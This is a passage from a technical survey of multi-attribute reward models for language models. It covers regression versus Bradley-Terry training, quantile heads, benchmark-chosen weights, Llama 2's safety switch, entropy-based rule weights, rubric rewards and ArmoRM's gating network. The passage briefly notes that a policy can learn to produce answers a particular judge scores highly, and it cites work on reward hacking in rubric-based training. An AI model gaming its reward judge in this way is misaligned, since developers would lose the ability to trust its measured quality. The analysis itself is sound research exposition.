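The margin loss requires a wider gap between the two scores when the preference is stronger. If raters found an answer much better and the model scores it only one point higher, the margin loss is 2.13, even though the model ranks the two answers correctly. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is 0.94 in that case. It gives strong preferences more weight, as if those pairs appeared several times in the data, without requiring a particular gap.

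| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, all five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, regular | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
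| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The five-attribute model scored 92.4 on RewardBench, 0.6 points below the model that learned helpfulness alone, even though Wang and colleagues chose its weights using RewardBench itself. They tried every weight from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each of the five scores and kept the combination that did best. One of the roughly four million combinations gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0, so the helpfulness head can't have scored above 92.4 on its own. Learning the other four attributes therefore did not make it better than a head trained alone.

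The gap is too small to show that the extra heads reduce accuracy. The standard error of an overall score at this level is about half a point, and Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report. When they removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench, the score of the last model in the table fell from 93.7 to 93.3, a bigger change than the gap between the best regression and Bradley-Terry models. It is reasonable to treat the result as a tie, which still gives no support to the expectation that five ratings would beat one.

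The June paper conflated two claims, that graded labels carry more information than binary ones and that several attributes carry more information than one. The results are consistent with the first claim. Regression on one graded rating beat regular Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points, and adding preference strength to the Bradley-Terry loss closed most of the gap. Using several attributes showed no benefit over using one in this comparison, which is less surprising given that the correctness ratings nearly duplicate the helpfulness ratings. The result might differ on a dataset with a safety attribute and many prompts where safety and helpfulness conflict.

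The comparison between regression and Bradley-Terry is weakened by a difference in training data. Both methods drew on the same pool of prompts and answers, but Wang and colleagues dropped pairs without a clear winner, which left 6,766 pairs for Bradley-Terry training. The regression models could learn from about 20,000 rated answers, including evenly matched ones. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison on a range of smaller backbones and found that regression won by a large margin, though by much less on the stronger backbones. This supports using regression with modest backbones, but it is evidence about the training loss, not the number of attributes.

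Combining the methods in sequence worked best. Starting with the helpfulness regression and continuing with scaled Bradley-Terry gave 93.7, while the reverse order gave 92.2. Wang and colleagues explain that Bradley-Terry scores can lie far outside the 0 to 4 range, so a regression that starts from them begins with very large errors. The gain also depended on the new labels, since using pairs made from the old helpfulness ratings in the second stage gave 92.9, no better than regression alone. In a final step, the team moved the network's parameters about 1.5 times as far in the direction the second stage had changed them. This raised the score to 94.1 and put the model first on the leaderboard in October 2024.

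That model outputs a single score. Wang and colleagues say that using helpfulness alone is simpler because it avoids conflicts between attributes and the need to weight them. They still recommend regression models for filtering data, and note that five scores give more insight into an answer. The team had earlier argued that separate heads improve accuracy, but it chose a single score when it wanted the most accurate model. The model's successor for *HelpSteer3-Preference* is also a single-score model trained with the scaled loss.

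Joint training is another way to combine preference data and attribute ratings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that training attribute heads alongside a preference head makes the attribute heads more accurate on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, a harder test that varies the style of the answers. The original hope was the reverse, that attribute ratings would improve the judgment of preferences.

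RewardBench is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. The model that scored 94.1 trailed Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B by 5.7 points on Chat-Hard. Wang and colleagues found that the two models were within 2.2 points of each other on human-labelled items, but 10.8 to 19.2 points apart on those labelled by GPT-4. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgments, so part of its lead may reflect agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

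### Heads that predict a range of ratings

Squared error has a drawback when raters disagree. If half of a group of similar answers got 1 and half got 3, the prediction with the lowest loss is 2, a rating that none of them received. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, replaces each head with several, which predict different points in the distribution of ratings. The head for τ = 0.9, for example, should output a value that 90% of ratings fall below. Its loss for a prediction q and a rating l is

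$$\rho_\tau(l,q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,|l-q| & \text{if } l \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,|l-q| & \text{if } l < q \end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.9, a prediction one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss and a prediction one point too high adds 0.1, so training raises the output until few ratings lie above it. The heads are linear and the backbone stays frozen. A gate then sets the weight of each attribute, much as in ArmoRM.

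With an 8B Llama 3 backbone, this model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM and 83.6 for a Bradley-Terry model with the same kind of backbone. The gain over ArmoRM could be due to chance. The gap to the Bradley-Terry model is large, but the training data wasn't held constant, as it largely was in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to separate attributes.

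Predicting a distribution can also help avoid answers that some people would find very bad. Dorka scores an answer by the average of −e^(−λr) over its predicted rewards r, where a higher λ puts more emphasis on low rewards. With λ = 1, an answer with a certain reward of 2 gets −0.14, and one equally likely to have a reward of 0 or 4 gets −0.51, although both average 2. He reports that a policy trained this way produced fewer extremely poor answers. Besides the weights, someone has to choose λ, which is a value judgment about how much a bad experience for some users should count against a good one for others.

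The predicted range can understate disagreement. Filtering removed much of the raters' disagreement from HelpSteer2, so heads trained on it would have little of that disagreement to learn from. The combining step can also hide conflicts between attributes. Dorka calls the combined distribution a mixture, but computes it by taking a weighted average of the attributes' values at each quantile, which is a different operation. If one attribute's score is certainly 0 and another's is certainly 1, a mixture with equal weights would put half the probability on 0 and half on 1. Averaging the quantiles gives 0.5 at every quantile, so the result doesn't show that the attributes disagree.

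### Separate backbones and larger heads

Some designs give each attribute its own backbone, as Williams did with his dozen or so preference models. Training on one attribute then can't change the scores for another, but the compute needed to score an answer grows with the number of attributes. Putting all the heads on a shared, frozen backbone takes less compute, and a developer can still retrain one head without affecting the others. But the heads can only use what the backbone already represents, and a linear head may be too simple to extract it.

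*IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) uses larger heads. Its reward model scores questions that a reviewer might ask about a scientific paper on three yes/no attributes: whether answering takes real thought (effort), whether specific content from the paper backs the question (evidence), and whether the question refers to what the paper does (grounding). The backbone is OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which stays frozen. The model pools the representations of the last 50 tokens that the backbone generates into one list of 2,880 numbers. For each attribute, a separate small Transformer, the type of network that language models use, turns this list into a yes or no. Since the ratings are labels, the heads learn with cross-entropy, a loss for classification, instead of squared error. The final score is the number of yeses, so the three attributes have equal weight.

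Experts had rated 572 questions, and the model with larger heads matched their labels on 72% of held-out examples. No version with simpler heads did better than 67%, and training the backbone as well added only about one percentage point. The larger heads took less than half an hour to train on one graphics processor. So, at least on this narrow task, training larger heads alone may give most of the benefit of also training the backbone, with much less compute.

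Sharma and colleagues report 72% accuracy for the heads and 53% for GPT-5, which had no training on the experts' labels. But accuracy alone can't show how well the heads distinguish good questions from bad ones, because most of the labels were probably "no". Averaged over the study's four sources of questions, experts said yes for effort on about 29% of questions, for evidence on 18% and for grounding on 29%. If the held-out examples had the same mix, a model that always answered no would be right about 75% of the time.

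### Multi-attribute models on RewardBench 2

By 2025 the best reward models were scoring so well on RewardBench that it could barely separate them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. In most of its six domains a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version.

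| Model | Type | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Generative | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Quantile heads | 76.7 | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 |
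| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Single score | 75.8 | 73.7 | 40.3 | 70.5 | 94.2 |

QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a larger model of Dorka's design, came eighth in the table of leading models. The top model gives a single score and has less than a third as many parameters. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is a closer comparison because it is a single-score model of the same size and from the same model family. QRM scores 0.9 points higher, which is about the standard error of a score on this test. The table covers models released up to 2025, and developers have since replaced the generative models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the table is a poor guide to how generative models compare now.

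Generative reward models, which write out a judgment in words, have improved a lot. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model that learned to write a justification before choosing an answer scored 88.1 on the first RewardBench, while one that learned to give only the choice scored 90.0. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the approach failed again with an ordinary Llama model but worked when Wang and colleagues started from a model trained to reason before answering. Written judgments are an alternative to attribute scores for explaining a decision, but they can take hundreds of tokens to generate, while an attribute model needs about as much computation as generating one token.

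Malik and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts its usefulness. When a language model wrote 16 answers and a reward model picked the best, the score predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. In reinforcement learning, however, they trained policies against 17 single-score reward models, and those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy were built on different starting models, even if the reward model scored high. One example was pairing reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct with a policy that started from Tulu 3, although both starting models derive from the same base model. If the same holds for multi-attribute models, a half-point difference between five heads and one would not noticeably affect a policy trained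 by reinforcement learning.

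## How can written weights and rules turn several scores into one?

The simplest way to combine attribute scores is a weighted sum with the same weights for every prompt. For their HelpSteer2 reward model with a 70B backbone, Wang and colleagues combined three of the five scores into what they call a goodness score:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

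The goodness score was used to train policies in two ways. In one experiment, a language model wrote ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the answers with the highest and lowest goodness scores became the chosen and rejected examples for further training. In the other, the goodness score was the reward in reinforcement learning.

### Weights chosen by a benchmark

Wang and colleagues picked these weights because they best separated the chosen from the rejected answers in RewardBench. On its model cards for *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM* and *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, NVIDIA also recommends weights for all five scores, and the HelpSteer2 paper says those weights came from "a search for optimal weights".

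| Attribute | Goodness score, 70B | Model card, 70B | Model card, 340B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | not used | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | not used | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The weights came out of a search, although the negative weight on verbosity looks like a deliberate penalty for padding. On the 70B card, one extra point of verbosity lowers the combined score as much as losing half a point of correctness. But complexity has a larger positive weight, so an answer that becomes one point wordier and one point more complex gains 0.15 overall. A high complexity score means expert-sounding language, and a developer who deliberately rewarded that would have to defend the choice. The search may have produced this weight because the better answers in RewardBench, which has many mathematics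 and coding items, also tended to be more technical.

The goodness score leaves out both terms, so NVIDIA trained its policies without the length penalty it recommends for the same reward model. This didn't make the policies' answers longer, but an outsider who read only the model card would be wrong about which reward the policies were trained on.

Helpfulness and correctness scores nearly coincide, so a search can produce very different weights that rank answers almost equally well. The fall in the helpfulness weight from 0.65 to 0.30 is therefore not evidence of a change in priorities.

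Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *ENCORE* that choosing weights on a benchmark risks data leakage, in which information from the test gets into the model and inflates its score. They add that such weights often work poorly on other data. Another problem is that, although the weights are public, the value judgment behind their trade-off was made by whoever decided which answer in each RewardBench pair was better.

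### Llama 2's switch between safety and helpfulness

Meta used a written rule to stop high helpfulness scores from outweighing low safety scores, as they can in a weighted sum. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on its chat models of that name, describes the rule. The company trained two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because it suspected that the tension between the two aims might confuse a single model. Each gives a score between 0 and 1, and the rule selects one of them:

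$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt, or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw out an unsafe answer. On those prompts helpfulness has no effect, so a flat refusal with a safety score of 0.95 beats a careful explanation with a score of 0.90. On all other prompts, the safety score matters only when it falls below the threshold, so answers with safety scores of 0.2 and 0.99 are compared on helpfulness alone.

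On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers the threshold flagged were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but it missed 45% of the unsafe answers (a recall of 0.55). If the same rates held on untagged prompts, nearly half of the unsafe answers there would be scored on helpfulness alone, so the rule relies heavily on the tags being right.

The switch can also give an unsafe answer a higher reward than a safe one, because it compares scores from two different models. Suppose an untagged prompt has one unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 and one safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05. Those scores become their rewards, so the unsafe answer ranks higher. Before training, Meta applied the logit function, which reverses the sigmoid, and then rescaled the results to a standard spread. This made training more stable, but neither step changes the order of the two answers. How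 often such cases arise depends on how low helpfulness scores tend to fall.

### Should a rule count for less if its ratings are spread out?

Li and colleagues wanted weights that needed neither a benchmark search nor further training. Their method works in five steps:

1. With help from GPT-4, the team selected ten safety rules from a pool of 100. One is "The response should not stereotype based on race, gender, or sexual orientation."
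2. Llama 3 70B rated both answers in about 70,000 preference pairs on each rule, from 0 to 1. The pairs came from HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, another public safety dataset.
3. The team trained an 8B reward model with ten heads to predict these ratings.
4. For each rule k they calculated the entropy of its ratings, H_k = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers that received a given rating. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating, and highest if all the possible ratings are equally common.
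5. Each rule then received a weight that falls as its entropy rises:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2$$

In an example with two rules, the first gives 90% of answers a rating of 1 and the rest 0, so its entropy is 0.33 with natural logarithms. The second spreads its ratings evenly over five values, for an entropy of 1.61. The first rule gets a weight of 0.66 and the second 0.34. A larger τ would bring the weights closer together, and a much smaller one would give the first rule nearly all the weight.

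The evidence for this method is that, across the ten rules, those with higher entropy tended to be worse at picking the answer people preferred, with a correlation of −0.93 on the combined data. An extended version of *ENCORE* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.89 with twenty rules and a smaller model as the rater.

Li and colleagues tested the reward model on the five safety tasks in RewardBench. The table includes two of them. Do Not Answer contains questions a model should refuse, and Should Respond contains harmless questions that a cautious model might refuse by mistake. All the models start from the same network.

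| Combination | Do Not Answer | Should Respond | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, no attributes | 80.8 | 60.0 | 82.7 |
| Ten heads, random weights | 81.6 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten heads, learned gate | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Ten heads, entropy weights | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

Entropy weights beat equal weights by three points, mostly because of the Do Not Answer task. On a second backbone the reported lead is larger, 83.1 against 77.7, but that result is unreliable. Its accuracies on the five tasks are identical to those the extended version reports for a different experiment, with an average of 87.3. The same five figures can't have two averages, so at least one row contains an error.

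Li and colleagues also offer a theorem that a rule with maximum entropy would get almost no weight if a developer learned the weights from preferences. The proof assumes that such a rule predicts which answer people prefer no better than guessing, but maximum entropy doesn't imply this. Entropy describes how ratings are spread over all answers, while accuracy depends on which answers get the high ratings. For example, a rule could rate preferred answers 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 equally often, and rejected answers 0, 0.2 or 0.4 equally often. Its ratings would have the highest entropy possible with six values, yet it would pick the preferred answer every time. Conversely, a rule that gives 95% of answers a 1 and the rest a 0 at random has very low entropy, so weighting by entropy would give it a high weight even though it carries no information.

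The correlation is real in these datasets, but the wording of the rules may partly explain it. The extended version singles out rule 8 for its high entropy. The rule is titled "Non-Encouragement of Violence", but the text given to the rater is "The response should condemn violence." An answer about tax returns has no reason to condemn violence, yet the rater still has to score it on this rule. The rule about stereotypes doesn't have this problem, since an answer on an unrelated subject passes. If this is why the ratings for rule 8 are so spread out, rewriting the rule to match its title would be better than reducing its weight, which also weakens the rule on prompts where violence is the issue.

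High entropy thus justifies inspecting a rule but only weakly justifies giving it less weight. Developers with human preference data can measure each rule's accuracy directly, as Li and colleagues did to find the correlation. Without such data, they have to assume that the correlation holds for their own rules. Even a perfect measure of a rule's reliability would not measure its importance. A developer who adopts this formula therefore accepts that a serious harm that is hard to rate counts for less than a minor one that is easy to rate.

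### Rubrics written for each prompt

Ten fixed rules can't cover what matters in every answer. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of individually weighted criteria written for one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a system at Scale AI for medicine and science, with about 20,000 prompts in each field.

GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for medicine, and o3-mini wrote those for science. For each prompt, the model used a reference answer to produce 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers set the weights by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Pitfalls are worded as mistakes to avoid, so an answer earns the 0.9 by avoiding the mistake. During training, a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether an answer met each criterion.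 The reward was the total weight of the criteria the answer met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

An invented rubric for a medical question shows how this works:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely diagnosis | Essential | 1.0 | met | met |
| Tells the patient to seek urgent care | Essential | 1.0 | met | met |
| Explains which test would confirm it | Important | 0.7 | met | not met |
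| Mentions how common the condition is | Optional | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Avoids a drug that is dangerous for this patient | Pitfall | 0.9 | not met | met |
| **Reward** | | 3.9 in total | 3.0 / 3.9 = 0.77 | 2.9 / 3.9 = 0.74 |

Answer A recommends a dangerous drug and still wins, because an explanation and a statistic together outweigh the pitfall. Anyone who reads the four weights can see this problem and argue for a higher weight for the pitfall.

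Gunjal and colleagues compared this explicit sum with an implicit version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. They trained a 7B policy with each, and the implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, its policy scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's score without any rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than using tailored rubrics.

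The HealthBench gain may be somewhat overstated, since GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, and a policy can learn to produce answers that a particular judge scores highly. The multiple-choice result is smaller but less open to this objection. In a separate test with fewer prompts, implicit scoring with model-written rubrics reached 35.9% on HealthBench, about the same as with physicians' rubrics (34.8%). With model-written rubrics produced without a reference answer, it reached only 32.0%.

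The implicit version works well, but it leaves the trade-offs to the judge. People can read the criteria and their labels, but they can't look up how much the judge let one criterion offset another. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights are easier to interpret and leave the choice to developers. They call fixed sums brittle and hard to tune.

Later systems have kept explicit weights and changed the rules around them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version with negative weights for undesirable properties:

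$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here g_k is 1 if the judge finds that criterion k holds and 0 if not. An answer gets credit for every fault it avoids. If the positive weights add up to 5 and the negative ones to −3, a blank answer scores 3/8. Like the offsets in Bradley-Terry scores, this credit matters only when a developer compares rewards across prompts.

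In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several leading language models draft criteria independently, and a second step merges them into one list. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as an option letter or a time of day, a program rather than a judge checks it. This leaves fewer judgments open to error, although models still draft the criteria.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, adds a veto. Only the positive criteria earn credit, and a confirmed pitfall cancels all credit, including any for a correct final answer. Under this rule, answer A in the medical example would score 0, and B would score 2.0 out of 3.0, or 0.67.

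### An option that no weights can choose

A weighted sum can miss a reasonable compromise whatever the weights. Suppose a risky question has three possible answers, scored for helpfulness and safety: full instructions (1, 0), a careful partial answer (0.45, 0.45) and a refusal (0, 1). All three are on the Pareto front, the set of options in which no attribute can be improved without worsening another. A developer could reasonably want the partial answer, but no positive weights give it the highest total.

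If the weights are w for helpfulness and 1 − w for safety, the three answers score

$$w, \qquad 0.45w + 0.45(1-w) = 0.45, \qquad 1-w$$

The partial answer is never chosen, because either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5. As the developer raises w, the weight on safety, the choice switches directly from full instructions to refusal when w passes 0.5. At exactly 0.5, those two tie and still outscore the partial answer. If the partial answer had scored 0.55 on both attributes, it would have been chosen at equal weights.

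A policy that gave full instructions half the time and refused the other half would average 0.5 on both attributes, which is better than 0.45. A weighted sum gives this policy the same score as a single answer that scores 0.5 on each. That may be acceptable across a large number of users, but each user gets only one answer, and half of them would receive dangerous instructions.

A developer whose model swings between reckless answers and refusals may therefore keep adjusting the weights without fixing the problem. How often this happens depends on the quality of the intermediate answers, which may be better than in this example. A skilled writer can answer many risky questions in a way that is both fairly useful and fairly safe.

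### Weights depend on the range of the scores

A weight means little without the scale of its score. Keeney and Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a classic of multi-criteria decision analysis, treats a weight as the value of moving one attribute from the worst level under consideration to the best. Weighting safety against helpfulness therefore means asking whether going from the least safe to the safest of the available answers is worth more than going from the least to the most helpful. Simply asking whether safety matters more than helpfulness is too vague to produce a weight.

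Suppose helpfulness and safety are each scored from 0 to 1 and weighted 0.5. Answer C scores 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.90 for safety, and answer D scores 0.50 and 0.98. C wins by 0.825 to 0.74. The developer then notices that safety scores never fall below 0.8 and stretches them so that 0.8 becomes 0 and 1.0 stays 1. C's safety score is now 0.5 and D's is 0.9, so D wins by 0.70 to 0.625, even though the answers and weights are the same. To keep the original trade-off, the developer would have to divide the safety weight by five, to 0.1.

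NVIDIA's published weights show the same effect. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of the human ratings in HelpSteer2 gives a rough idea of how much a typical difference on that attribute moves the total:

| Attribute | Weight, 70B | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 1.27 | 0.83 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
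| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

Coherence has more than half the weight of correctness but less than a third of its typical effect, because most answers in the dataset were about equally coherent. The reward model's scores may be spread differently from the ratings, so an outsider would have to run it on real answers to measure the exact effects.

A common remedy is to standardize the scores by dividing each one by its standard deviation before weighting. This makes the weights easier to compare, but their effect then depends on the dataset used to calculate the standard deviations. With equal weights on standardized scores, one raw point of coherence would count as much as 1.29 points of correctness using the standard deviations in the first HelpSteer dataset, and 1.95 points using those in HelpSteer2. Switching from the first dataset to the second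 would raise the value of coherence relative to correctness by about half, even with the same weights. Standardizing the total after combining the scores, as Wang and colleagues did with the goodness score, does not change the trade-off between them.

Keeney and Raiffa also state that adding scores is justified only if the trade-off between any two attributes does not depend on the level of the others. Attributes of answers can easily break this condition. A user may accept a longer answer in exchange for a clearer one if the content is right, but may want the answer to be as short as possible if the content is wrong, so no fixed weight on verbosity fits both cases.

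### Minimums, thresholds and log-sigmoids

Non-linear rules can select the partial answer that a weighted sum never selects. These rules differ in how much a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another.

| Rule | Full instructions (1, 0) | Partial answer (0.45, 0.45) | Refusal (0, 1) | Assumption about compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Any loss can be made up at a constant rate |
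| Minimum | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | Nothing makes up for the worst score |
| Threshold: safety at least 0.4, then helpfulness | rejected | 0.45 | 0 | None below the threshold; extra safety above it counts for nothing |
| Log-sigmoid, reference 0.5 | −1.448 | −1.437 | −1.448 | Gains count for less and less, and losses for more |

Taking the minimum requires a stronger assumption about the scales than a weighted sum does, namely that 0.45 for helpfulness is as bad as 0.45 for safety. It also ignores all but the worst score. An answer with scores of 0.45 and 0.99 ties with the partial answer, so a policy gets no reward for improving the higher score.

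A threshold suits attributes with a minimum acceptable level, such as a legal requirement. Changing that level can change which response wins. At 0.4 the partial answer wins, but at 0.5 only the refusal passes. Llama 2's switch and the veto in *V-Rubrics* are similar rules, though a veto depends on a judge's yes or no and has no adjustable level.

The log-sigmoid rule is a compromise. It compares each score r_i with a reference level b_i, transforms the difference and then adds up the results:

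$$R = \sum_i \ln \sigma(r_i - b_i)$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r_i − b_i) is the probability that a person judging only attribute i would prefer this answer to one at the reference level. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so if the judgments are independent, the total rises with the probability that the answer beats the reference on every attribute. Helpfulness and correctness aren't independent in HelpSteer2, so including both would count much the same judgment twice.

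Suppose answer E is 3 points above the reference for helpfulness and 1 point below it for safety, and answer F is 0.8 above on both. A plain sum ranks E higher, by 2.0 to 1.6. Taking the log-sigmoid of each score before adding ranks F higher, because E gets −0.05 − 1.31 = −1.36 and F gets −0.37 − 0.37 = −0.74. More helpfulness could not raise E's total above −1.31, because the log-sigmoid of a score is never above zero.

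Like weights, the reference levels can change which answer scores higher. If the developer lowers the reference for safety by two points, E scores −0.36 and F −0.43, so E ranks first again. In a plain sum, the same change would add two points to both answers and leave their order unchanged. Deciding what level of safety counts as ordinary is as much a value judgment as choosing a weight of 0.8.

All three rules are also more sensitive than a weighted sum to errors in a single head. In a sum where safety has a weight of 0.2, a safety score that is wrong by 0.3 shifts the total by 0.06. Under a minimum or a threshold, the same error can decide the result. A developer who won't trade safety for other qualities therefore needs a more accurate safety score than one who will.

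## How does a learned gate set the weights for each prompt?

Most hand-written weights and rules make the same trade-off on every prompt. Wang and colleagues, the university team behind ArmoRM (not the NVIDIA team), call fixed weights too rigid. They want safety to weigh heavily on prompts that could easily draw out an unsafe answer, so that safe answers rank higher. On a mathematics problem, where safety hardly matters, they want most of the weight on attributes related to helpfulness. Llama 2's switch makes a similar distinction, but Meta had to tag the prompts for it. ArmoRM's gate sets the weights from the prompt itself, without tags.

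### Nineteen heads on a frozen backbone

The backbone is a Llama 3 8B model already trained as a single-score reward model with a Bradley-Terry objective. Wang and colleagues froze it and fitted 19 linear heads by regression on ratings from eight datasets.

| Dataset | Rated examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
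| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
| BeaverTails (a subset) | 30,000 | is-safe |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Prometheus score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | score from a model acting as judge |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | none of its own; adds ratings to UltraFeedback's instruction-following |

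Only one of the 19 heads comes from a safety dataset, which supplies about 5% of the examples. At least three others (UltraFeedback's overall score, Capybara's overall quality and the OpenOrca judge's score) rate the response as a whole instead of a specific quality. Each of these ratings already contains a trade-off between attributes, so an outsider can learn little from a large weight on one of them about which attributes raise the model's score.

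The datasets use different scales, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues converted all ratings linearly to a range of roughly 0 to 1, with 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe" in BeaverTails. The sample code on their ArmoRM model card turns HelpSteer scores back into ratings by multiplying by 5 and subtracting 0.5, so ratings of 0 and 4 correspond to scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The code's example is a list of synonyms for "beautiful", which human raters gave 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2 on the five HelpSteer attributes. The heads predict 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3.

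No answer has all 19 ratings. An answer from HelpSteer has five, for example, and none of them is for safety. The loss therefore skips the missing ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)} \; \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{rated}(x,y)} \big(w_i \cdot h(x,y) - l_i\big)^2$$

Here h is the backbone's representation of the prompt and answer, w_i holds the coefficients of head i, and l_i is the rating. With a frozen backbone, this splits into 19 separate regressions. The is-safe head learns only from BeaverTails, whose prompts people wrote to provoke harmful answers, and the five code heads learn only from answers about code. In use, however, ArmoRM applies all 19 heads to every answer, so the safety score of a cake recipe, for example, is extrapolated from a very different kind of conversation.

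Wang and colleagues also kept near-duplicate attributes separate. There are two helpfulness heads, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. The team kept them separate because people rated one dataset and GPT-4 rated the other, using different guidelines. Separate heads are sensible for regression, but they make the weights harder to interpret, because the gate can move weight between two similar heads with little effect on the ranking.

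### From prompt to weights

The gate works in three steps:

1. It takes the backbone's representation of the last token of the prompt. The backbone reads from left to right, so this representation can't depend on the answer that follows. Scoring the answer produces it anyway, at no extra cost.
2. A network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units turns the representation into 19 numbers, z_1 to z_19.
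3. A softmax function turns these into weights that are positive and sum to one:

$$g_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the model had only three heads and the gate's outputs were 2, 0 and 0, the weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The final score is the weighted sum of the attribute scores, after a correction for verbosity.

Wang and colleagues call this a mixture of experts, a term that usually refers to a model with several sub-networks and a gate that sends each input to a few of them. In ArmoRM, the "experts" are the 19 attribute scores. The model computes all 19 for every input, and the gate only sets their weights.

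Since the heads are linear and share one representation, the sum simplifies. Without the verbosity correction it is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(w_i \cdot h(x,y)\big) = \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,w_i\Big)\cdot h(x,y)$$

For any one prompt, ArmoRM is equivalent to an ordinary reward model with a single linear head, which the gate forms as a weighted sum of 19 already trained heads. It therefore has the same limits as any weighted sum, and no weights from the gate could give the highest score to the careful partial answer that scored 0.45 on both helpfulness and safety.

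### How the gate learns

Nobody told the gate which attributes should matter on which prompts. Wang and colleagues froze the backbone and the heads and trained the gate on pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_{\text{chosen}} - R_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

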